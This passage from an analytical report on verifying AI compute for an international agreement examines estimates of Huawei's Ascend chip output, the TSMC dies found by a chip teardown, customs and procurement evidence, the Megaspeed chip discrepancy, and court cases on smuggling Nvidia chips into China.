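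The deterrent is weakest when the government itself wants the secret kept. Under the US Securities Exchange Act, the head of a federal agency responsible for national security can direct a company in writing to cooperate on a secret matter, exempting it from liability for breaking the usual rules on accurate books and controls. The exemption does not permit lying to investors, but Chinese negotiators would surely ask about it. American negotiators would object that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, does not publish the chip revenue needed for the estimate.

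## Chip teardowns and the disputed count of Huawei's output

Without figures for Huawei's chip revenue, analysts have had to look for other evidence of its output. Some have bought Huawei's chips and taken them apart to find out who made the components. Others have tried to calculate how many chips Huawei could have built from the silicon, memory and machines it obtained. Analysts now have fairly clear evidence of where the parts came from, but they still disagree about how many chips Huawei made.

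### What a teardown can establish

Huawei's AI chips, the Ascend series, come on cards that plug into servers. TechInsights, a Canadian company that sells analyses of other companies' chips, bought one such card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Each foundry builds transistors and wiring to its own dimensions, so engineers with a good microscope can tell which foundry made a die and on which process, and can usually identify the memory supplier. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the process (TSMC's N7+), memory interfaces and manufacturing cost of the first Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019.

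Examining a single chip doesn't reveal how many others exist. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from serial numbers, but a company that wants to hide its output can number its chips at random.

One chip also does not prove that the rest are the same. If ten randomly chosen cards all contained TSMC dies, another foundry could still have made up to 26 percent of the dies, at 95 percent confidence. With thirty cards, the limit falls to 10 percent. The cards that reach a laboratory are not a random sample, because they come from whoever is willing to sell. The Ascend 910B may well have had two manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described photographs of a 910B die with fewer cores than the original 910, and attributed the 910B die to SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry.

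### How the TSMC dies came to light

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020, and the trade press had therefore described Huawei's 910B as SMIC's work. On October 22, 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' latest AI processors were made by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made chip in Huawei's hardware. TechInsights had not published its analysis, so Bloomberg relied on people who knew about it. Tom's Hardware covered the finding in *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* but thought it impossible for Huawei to pass off such a complex design as an intermediary's own.

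Reuters and The Information soon identified Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the intermediary that had ordered the dies, and Sophgo denied it, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TechNode's *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC, triggering US export control investigation* (2024) reported that TSMC said it had contacted the US Commerce Department itself. TSMC also stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the department ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to China, and in January it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei, according to Reuters' *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

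The teardown did not provide a count of dies. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than 2 million dies, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* traced this figure to government officials, so it did not really come from commercial intelligence. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million matching dies, which had probably ended up with Huawei. SemiAnalysis uses a figure of 2.9 million.

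The value of the wafers gives a rough check on the estimate of 2.9 million working dies. Epoch AI puts that value at about $500 million, which would buy 50,000 wafers if each cost $10,000. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size (665 square millimeters), so 50,000 wafers would hold about 4 million. If 2.9 million of those worked, the yield would be 72 percent, which is plausible for a mature TSMC process. The estimates are consistent with one another, though they may share a source.

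TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, so the first ones were probably more than a year old when TechInsights found one. CSIS published its count five months later. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million of the newer 910C, which uses two. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, those chips would provide as much compute as about 1.1 million H100s, more than 80 times the 13,000 needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

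This happened at TSMC, the foundry that analysts watch most closely. But $500 million was only about 0.3 percent of TSMC's revenue over those two years, so nobody would have noticed it in the accounts.

TechInsights (2025) finished its first analyses of Huawei's 910C in August 2025 and released them only to subscribers. By October it had concluded that Huawei was still using some components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the chip, according to Strom's *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*. This finding does not show whether the parts were old stock or new purchases. Further teardowns may also become harder because China has put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List over the TSMC finding, as American Affairs noted.

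### Estimates from 200,000 to 805,000

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, gives the most detailed public count. Epoch AI has collected several others, including figures from the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the Financial Times. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported a forecast by Mizuho, a Japanese bank. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the Commerce Department's figure and one from people familiar with Huawei's plans.

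| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 (152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs) |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 (200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs) |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 (350,000 of each) |
| Mizuho | none | 700,000 (all models) |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | none | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Bloomberg | none | about 300,000 (910C only) |
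| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | none |
| Commerce Department | none | 200,000 |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Bloomberg's 300,000 covers only the 910C and is close to Bernstein's figure for that chip. Epoch AI guesses that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, without TSMC dies or imported memory. If so, the department's 200,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 could both be right, with the other 605,000 chips containing foreign parts. Even if all 605,000 were 910Cs, they would need only 1.2 million TSMC dies.

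The 2024 estimates are harder to reconcile because no difference in scope explains why they disagree. The Chinese news site 36kr reported about 400,000 910Bs, close to Bernstein's figure, but the Financial Times reported half as many.

The largest real disagreement is over how many dies SMIC made. The chips in SemiAnalysis's count for the two years contain about 2 million dies. If a fifth were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million, and TSMC had supplied 2.9 million. So every Ascend in that count could have been made with TSMC dies. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would go unused for lack of memory. A cap on chip production would need to limit this number, and estimates of it range from almost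 zero to about 2.5 million.

Experts also disagree about what the estimates are. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The nearest figure in the article by Patel and colleagues is 250,000 to 300,000, their forecast for 2026 using only Chinese memory. McGuire also treats 800,000 as an aggressive assumption and as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

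Estimates with similar chip counts can differ widely in compute. SemiAnalysis's chip count for 2025 is 15 percent higher than Bernstein's, but it includes far more of the more powerful 910Cs. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910B is worth about 0.35 H100e and a 910C about 0.77. At those rates, SemiAnalysis's total is about 550,000 H100e and Bernstein's about 390,000, a difference of more than 40 percent.

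### Dies, yield, memory and machines

Another approach is to estimate how many chips Huawei could have made. The first limit is yield. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone processor with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, dies of the 910C's size would have a yield of about 18 percent.

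For the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, Huawei cut the die to about 400 square millimeters. This would raise the yield to about 35 percent and fit more dies on each wafer. By this formula, SMIC would get about 50 good, though smaller, dies from a wafer instead of 14, without buying new machines.

Wafer capacity only loosely limits how many Ascend dies SMIC could have made. Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at around 30 percent, which would give 24 good dies per wafer. At that yield, SMIC would have needed about 61,000 wafers, or 5,000 a month, to make all the dies in SemiAnalysis's 2025 count. Patel and colleagues put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. SMIC also uses these lines for phone processors, but it could have made several times as many Ascend dies if it had prioritized them.

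HBM was a much tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the US controls took effect. Epoch AI used this figure to estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could make from the stockpile at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei got 80 percent of the memory and that 80 percent of chips survived packaging.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes | 208 million GB |
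| Huawei's 80 percent share | 166.4 million GB |
| Less 300,000 910Bs at 64 GB each, including packaging losses | 142.4 million GB |
| Less 610,000 910Cs at 128 GB each, including packaging losses | 44.8 million GB |
| Divided by 160 GB for each 910C that survives packaging | 280,000 chips |

The answer depends heavily on Huawei's share of the memory, which nobody outside China knows. If Huawei got 70 percent, it had enough left for 150,000 chips, and if it got 90 percent, it had enough for 410,000. The calculation also assumes a figure for past production, so it cannot settle the dispute about 2025. The whole stockpile would have been enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which is consistent with both 200,000 chips and 805,000.

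The supply of chipmaking equipment limits how fast China can add capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on this equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Most of the leading equipment makers are public companies, so their sales to China are fairly visible. But Chinese companies stockpile machines before new controls take effect, and restricted machines can arrive through third countries.

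In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials settled a case over 56 illegal shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, for a penalty of $252 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called the penalty the second-highest in the agency's history. Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023, so the agency had evidently not yet imposed the billion-dollar fine that Reuters' sources thought possible for TSMC.

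### Forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could smuggle in more memory. They thought the stockpile of foreign memory would run out and CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks. McGuire assumed Huawei would make a million chips, or 2 million in an aggressive scenario. Epoch AI's later estimate is 1.5 million, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

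Huawei seems to have gotten around the memory limit by redesigning the chip. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, was in mass production by early 2026 and probably uses a slower type of memory that CXMT could already make in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate consists of 750,000 of these chips, 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 of another 950 version with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 of that same version with smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

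An inspector who counted only HBM would therefore miss half of Huawei's chips and about 380,000 H100e of compute. Memory supply can limit chip output only while the designer keeps using the same kind of memory.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. At about two and a half H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, much lower than the 880,000 Epoch AI expects. The choice of unit may explain part of the gap, because the B300's lead over the Ascend 950 is larger in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit.

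Amazon's disclosure settled the count for Trainium2, but no official figure has done so for Huawei's chips. In the autumn of 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Even if that is true, we can't work out from his claim how many Ascend chips were sold, because Nvidia's sales in China are uncertain.

### Cambricon's published count

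Huawei's output would be far less disputed if the company published production and sales figures, as Cambricon does. Cambricon, which also uses SMIC, reported producing 127,673 chips in 2025, about 10,000 more than it sold. The difference should have gone into stock, where an auditor could count it.

Even these figures need interpretation. The growth rates in the same annual report imply that Cambricon produced 25,042 chips in 2024 but sold 38,943. It could have sold the other 13,901 from older stock. Epoch AI instead treats the 25,042 as Siyuan 590s and the rest as cheap chips for small devices, although both totals cover all of the company's products. Some evidence supports this reading, since ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year. That is about 80 percent of 25,042, close to the 79.1 percent of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer.

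Figures like these would be useful to a treaty body, but they cover little of China's compute. Epoch AI rates a Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100e, so the roughly 110,000 that Cambricon sold in 2025 come to about 29,000 H100e, or around 5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. The figures also come out late, because companies listed in Shanghai have until the end of April to publish their annual reports.

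### New chip plants and a secret machine

Huawei is also building its own plants. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip plants in Guanlan, Shenzhen, and linked them to Huawei. Patel and colleagues describe large new cleanrooms under construction and a growing set of shell companies around Huawei. They cite reporting that these plants could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

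Satellite images can show when a plant was built and how large it is, but they reveal little about its output. A plant that processes 20,000 wafers a month and makes only dies of the 910C's size would produce 2.9 million good ones a year at a yield of 15 percent, or 5.8 million at 30 percent. If the same plant made only phone processors, it would produce no AI chips but look much the same from above.

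A machine inside a building is even harder to find. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which until then only ASML had made. Former ASML engineers had helped finish it in early 2025. It filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

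The Reuters report appeared most of a year after the prototype was finished, and six years into the government's program. It relied mainly on two people who knew about the project. The laboratory had given recruits identity cards with false names, and Huawei, which coordinated much of the work, kept its teams apart. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive, who was better placed to know than most outsiders, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

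Public evidence had shown that China was trying to build an EUV machine, but not that it had succeeded. Policy documents offered large signing bonuses to chip experts working abroad, a team under a former ASML scientist filed eight EUV patents in 18 months, and a state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

The delay may matter less for a compute agreement than it first appears, because the prototype had made no chips and the report came about two years before the government's target date. Mass production would require many machines and a steady supply of precision mirrors, which would give outsiders more to notice. But a monitor cannot count on people inside a project talking, which is the only reason outsiders learned of the prototype.

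Something similar happened with an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which can also make 7-nanometer chips. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing DUV machines and planned to build about five that year and 20 in 2027. A day later Potkin identified the company as Aishengna in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, citing an anonymous source. Aishengna had no website, but corporate records listed its two state-owned shareholders, its 7 billion yuan of registered capital, and an address it shared with a known lithography startup. The company had existed since August 2023, but outsiders could learn little from its records until someone told them which name to look up.

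## Customs, procurement and corporate records

A company register is most useful to an investigator who already has a name to look up, and trade records are a good source of names. When servers cross a border legally, someone must describe them to customs, and in some countries outsiders can buy copies of these descriptions.

### How a shipment becomes a searchable record

The importer or its broker files a customs declaration that gives a tariff code, a short description of the goods, their quantity, weight and declared value, the country of origin, and the names of the shipper and consignee. Commercial vendors collect these declarations, or the shipping documents behind them, then translate them, standardize the company names and sell access to the data. Vendors seldom explain exactly how they obtained a country's records, so a subscriber usually can't tell which shipments are missing.

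Customs authorities use the tariff code mainly to determine the duty. Its first six digits follow the Harmonized System, which nearly all trading countries use, and each country adds digits of its own. None of the six-digit codes identifies AI chips. Code 8471.50 covers the processing units of computers, including servers, 8473.30 covers computer parts, and 8542.31 covers processors shipped as separate chips. A server with eight H100s can therefore share a code with an ordinary business server. US export controls use separate classification numbers that single out advanced chips, but foreign import declarations don't normally include them. Investigators therefore search the free-text description for a model name or part number, and their success depends on how much detail the broker entered.

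Most Nvidia chips also change hands several times, because the company sells largely through distributors and server makers. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers. A customs declaration for "10 servers" could cover 80 AI chips or none.

Access to records varies widely between countries.

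| Place | What outsiders can usually obtain |
|---|---|
| India, Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia | Individual shipments, through commercial vendors |
| United States | Individual imports by sea, unless the importer has asked for secrecy; only totals for air freight and exports |
| Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong, mainland China | Monthly totals by product and partner country |

The American records are of limited help because they leave out air freight, and AI hardware is valuable enough to ship by air. Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, and China, where smuggled chips end up, publish only trade totals. Records of individual shipments come mainly from countries in between, so an investigator may see the middle of a route but not where it starts or ends.

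### Comparing two countries' figures

Totals are still useful because the exporting and importing governments both record the same trade. Economists call checking one record against the other a mirror comparison. If Taiwan reports exporting $500 million of servers to a country that reports importing only $300 million from Taiwan, the other $200 million may have gone elsewhere.

One country's recorded exports rarely match its trading partner's recorded imports, even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose a Singapore distributor buys Taiwanese servers and sends them on to Malaysia. Taiwan may record an export to Singapore, while Malaysia, which records imports by country of origin, counts an import from Taiwan. The servers will seem to have disappeared in Singapore, and Malaysia's import will have no matching Taiwanese export. Free-trade zones cause similar mismatches, because some countries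 do not count goods as imports until they leave the zone for the domestic market. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out.

An ordinary delay in shipping or customs could also look like a serious violation when trade is growing fast. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processing units to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. March alone accounted for almost $2 billion. If goods took three days to arrive and clear customs, about $190 million of Taiwan's March exports would appear in Malaysia's April figures, enough to buy roughly 6,000 H100s.

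The surge was reasonably suspicious, but legal purchases could also explain it. Malaysia was building data centers quickly, and a US permit system for chip sales to Southeast Asia was due to start on May 15, which gave buyers a reason to hurry. (The Trump administration later scrapped the system.) National totals could not distinguish legal buyers from smugglers.

### Searching for chips by name

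In a study published in September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched individual records, combining Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company filings. In the trade data it identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

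The 50 shipments were worth $268,000 on average, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. At $32,000 a chip, they would amount to about 420 chips over three years. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. C4ADS considers its own total almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Traders who write "H100" on a form for a prohibited shipment are either careless or confident that no local official will object. A search for model names will therefore find the least cautious traders, and the number it finds is a poor guide to how many others there are.

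A better way to estimate detection probability would be to take smuggled shipments that prosecutors have already proved and count how many appear in the vendors' databases. If 5 of 100 appeared, a treaty body would at least have a rough detection rate of 5%. That rate might be too high, because prosecutors probably catch the less careful smugglers.

Investigators can sometimes follow goods through several countries by linking the countries' records. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) reports that Indian companies bought A100s, an older restricted chip, from Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan. A Mumbai company then supplied A100s to several firms in Malaysia. Elsewhere, one record named a freight forwarder, which hid the supplier's identity, and the investigators could not find the Chinese buyer, although its address was in a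 high-tech zone in Chengdu.

Procurement notices are unusual because they come from inside China. Public universities and institutes there publish tenders and results for many larger purchases, and a notice may name the buyer, the winning bidder, the price and the equipment. For an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents. Some of the buyers were on the US Entity List, which subjects organizations to special export restrictions. According to 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, Reuters later used public documents to identify four universities that had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted chips. Two were known for military research.

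In its September study, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts and were supplied through companies without credentials for such sales, so a search of contract titles alone could easily have missed them. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stricter checks on these intermediaries.

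Fifty-six chips would fill seven standard servers, which is enough to show that some chips get past the controls. But the large Chinese technology companies, which need far more compute than any university, don't have to publish their purchases. A notice also records that someone agreed to buy a server, which is weaker evidence than seeing it arrive. The last purchases in the study were more than seven months old when C4ADS published it.

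### Finding the owner

Once an investigator has a company's name, the corporate register may give its directors, shareholders, address, age and capital. These records can show that seemingly unrelated companies share a director or an office. Ownership research can also reveal that a domestic buyer has a foreign owner. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reported that one of the two companies was a "preferred partner" of Nvidia and that the other had changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent.

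Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends that exporters use specialized software to check such links before each sale. They could also compare a customer's declared use for the chips with its normal line of business. Avellar adds that the ownership check cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. A company can be what it claims to be on the day of the sale and still resell the chips a month later.

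The most revealing example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming business. In November 2023 its founder's company sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean businessman, and four days later Nvidia made it an official Cloud Partner, according to Thairath. At the end of 2023 Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times that amount. A supplier that compared those two figures would have had reason to ask where the money came from.

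Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Even if that is true, people other than shareholders can control a company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. C4ADS concludes only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

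Singapore's government also struggled to establish who was in charge of Megaspeed, despite having powers that outside researchers lack. It identified the founder, Alice Huang, as chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers, and suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role. It nevertheless decided there was too little evidence that she had committed a crime, according to the Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

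### The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites

Bloomberg counted Megaspeed's imports using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the vendor Big Trade Data. The records covered at least 136,000 GPUs from Megaspeed's launch in 2023 to November 2025. At the US government's request, Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's data centers and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

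The discrepancy emerged only when someone subtracted the number of chips counted during site visits from the number imported. Neither figure was especially suspicious alone, because the customs records showed a large company importing chips into countries where it could legally own them, and the site visits found many chips in working data centers. Researchers with a database subscription could have produced the import figure, but the physical count required access to the buildings.

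The missing chips were probably the most powerful ones. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that more than half of the imports came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells. "More than half" must refer to value if the other figures are right. If it referred to the number of chips, Megaspeed would have imported fewer than 68,000 older ones, but Nvidia's staff counted about 80,000. Around 55,000 Blackwells at $45,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, just over half of the $4.6 billion. That would leave 81,000 older chips, so nearly all the missing chips would be Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes a Blackwell share of 80 percent and estimates the missing compute at about 111,000 H100e.

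US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. In November 2026 it told the Associated Press that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and that media claims about it were "not supported by verifiable evidence". It did not answer specific allegations but said outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation. It has also announced an inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

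Nvidia says the chips were in storage. In December 2025 it said it had visited additional warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the products, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), later said that Nvidia had "counted every one". Storage is plausible because buyers often receive chips before their data centers have power, but it would have been expensive. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. If 32,000 of them, worth about $1.5 billion, sat idle for that long, an owner writing them off over five years would have lost about $150 million.

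Part of the gap may have come from timing. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Malaysian records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Blackwell model, in November 2025 alone. If Nvidia's staff had finished counting before that delivery, it would account for about a third of the missing chips. The confusion between chips and dies that affected Nvidia's own sales figures is a less likely cause. The November units cost about $45,000 each, which puts a rack of 72 chips at a believable $3.2 million if the units are whole chips, but at twice that if they are dies.

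Stanciuc also gives a different account of the 50,000, as chips missing from a list of sales through partners that Nvidia had given to US officials. If the list was incomplete, Nvidia could truthfully have reported finding every chip on it. That would explain why the company said in mid-November that the chips were "where they are supposed to be" while the customs records pointed to many more. An inspector under a compute agreement could be misled in the same way when checking a building against a register written by its owner.

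The physical count also has problems. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. If they were right, either the list of sites was wrong or some of the 86,000 chips were somewhere else. Nvidia has also said that it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the GB300s arrived. Those GB300s could have come from earlier orders or from a reseller. But in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told it did not, which is hard to reconcile with a ban already in force.

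The evidence shows a large unexplained gap but does not establish that 50,000 chips reached China. A list of serial numbers for the chips in the warehouses, checked by someone other than the seller, would settle much of the dispute. In November 2026, almost a year after Bloomberg published the discrepancy, Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported the chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry presumably had better access to Malaysian records than any data vendor.

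Customs records could correctly show that chips were in Malaysia without showing that customers in China were using them. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald describes such rentals as generally legal if neither the owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A limit on a country's stock of chips would not cover this computing power unless the agreement also counted rented capacity.

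### Loan documents in Shanghai

Lenders want to know exactly what they can seize if a borrower defaults, so loan filings can be more precise than customs forms. In late 2026, Chinese financing records listed a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. Another record listed a GB200 server at the same facility, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte replied that it had shipped racks to Malaysia under a license. Both accounts could be true if someone later moved a rack to China.

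In *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, Bonifacic (2026) reported that Bloomberg had traced one GB300 rack to Gigabyte and linked the Chinese data center to Alice Huang. Investigators can ask Gigabyte about that rack, and as its manufacturer, Gigabyte should know the first buyer. However, tracing one rack does not reveal what happened to the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites.

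According to Grunewald, other filings indicate that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rented banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. An investigator watching only AI companies would have had no reason to look up the drone distributor or the liquor seller's subsidiary. Borrowers also have reasons to misdescribe collateral, so loan documents need the same checking as customs forms.

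### When the declaration is false

A forged declaration can produce an ordinary trade record. In May 2026 Taiwanese authorities seized pallets of Super Micro servers, and a court in Keelung ordered the detention of three men whom prosecutors suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and possibly mainland China. The court found reason to suspect them of forgery and other crimes, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. An official told Agence France-Presse that some servers had cleared Taiwanese customs and gone to China via Japan (The Manila Times, 2026).

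Comparing Taiwan's export figures with Japan's import figures would not necessarily have exposed that route, because the two would agree if the servers really went to Japan first. The false claim would be about the final recipient, and neither government publishes records of individual shipments that outsiders could use to check it.

Early coverage concentrated on Japan. Konduparty, for instance, relayed Bloomberg's report that investigators were examining Japanese companies and trade routes. Japan had a much smaller part in the August charges. Prosecutors said that 74 servers had reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and only eight through Japan and then Hong Kong, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported eight defendants instead of nine. The prosecutors'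 claims remain allegations.

If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 servers contained 592 B300s, or about 1,480 H100e. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, they could reach its prohibited total of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. At $45,000 a chip, they would be worth about $27 million, little more than 1 percent of what Taiwan exported to Malaysia in March 2025, so no analyst would have noticed them in national totals.

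Super Micro said that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees. According to the charging document, as a safeguard, company staff had to visit the client's site for any purchase of more than eight high-end servers. Eight such servers hold 64 chips, well over the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e, so a buyer could exceed that limit without triggering a visit.

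## Court cases, investigative reporting and estimates of smuggling

Prosecutors can subpoena bank records, read suspects' messages and offer a witness a lighter sentence. Companies that sell trade data can't do any of this, so court files contain the most detailed public evidence of how AI chips reach China illegally. Reporters have added interviews with people who sell the chips there. Researchers combine the court files and reporting to estimate the total number of chips smuggled, including those nobody detected.

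### Accusations, admissions and sales talk

A US criminal case usually starts with a complaint, which is an investigator's sworn account of a suspected crime, or with an indictment, which a grand jury approves if it finds probable cause. Both give only the accusers' side. Texas prosecutors describe a complaint as "a formal accusation of criminal conduct, not evidence" in the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

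Even a well-documented accusation may involve no smuggled chips. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a case against three men, one of whom allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, about 600 of them allegedly containing restricted chips. Another allegedly warned a partner, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". The message is good evidence of intent, but a company's compliance checks stopped the order, and the men's next attempt also failed. An estimate of smuggling made by adding up the dollar figures in press reports would wrongly include this $170 million.

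A guilty plea is stronger evidence, because the defendant admits the crime in court and the judge must find that the facts support the plea. The admission may be narrower than the original accusation, since the two sides negotiate it. Defendants who cooperate in return for leniency can reveal a lot about other smugglers, but they have a reason to exaggerate what the others did.

A dealer who tells a reporter about a huge order faces no penalty for making it up, and may hope to impress customers. Interviews are better evidence of whether chips are on sale, and at what price, than of how large the orders are. Evidence of availability and price is stronger if the reporter sees a contract or the hardware.

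### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation into exports of H100s and H200s, is one of the few cases with an admission. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of these chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

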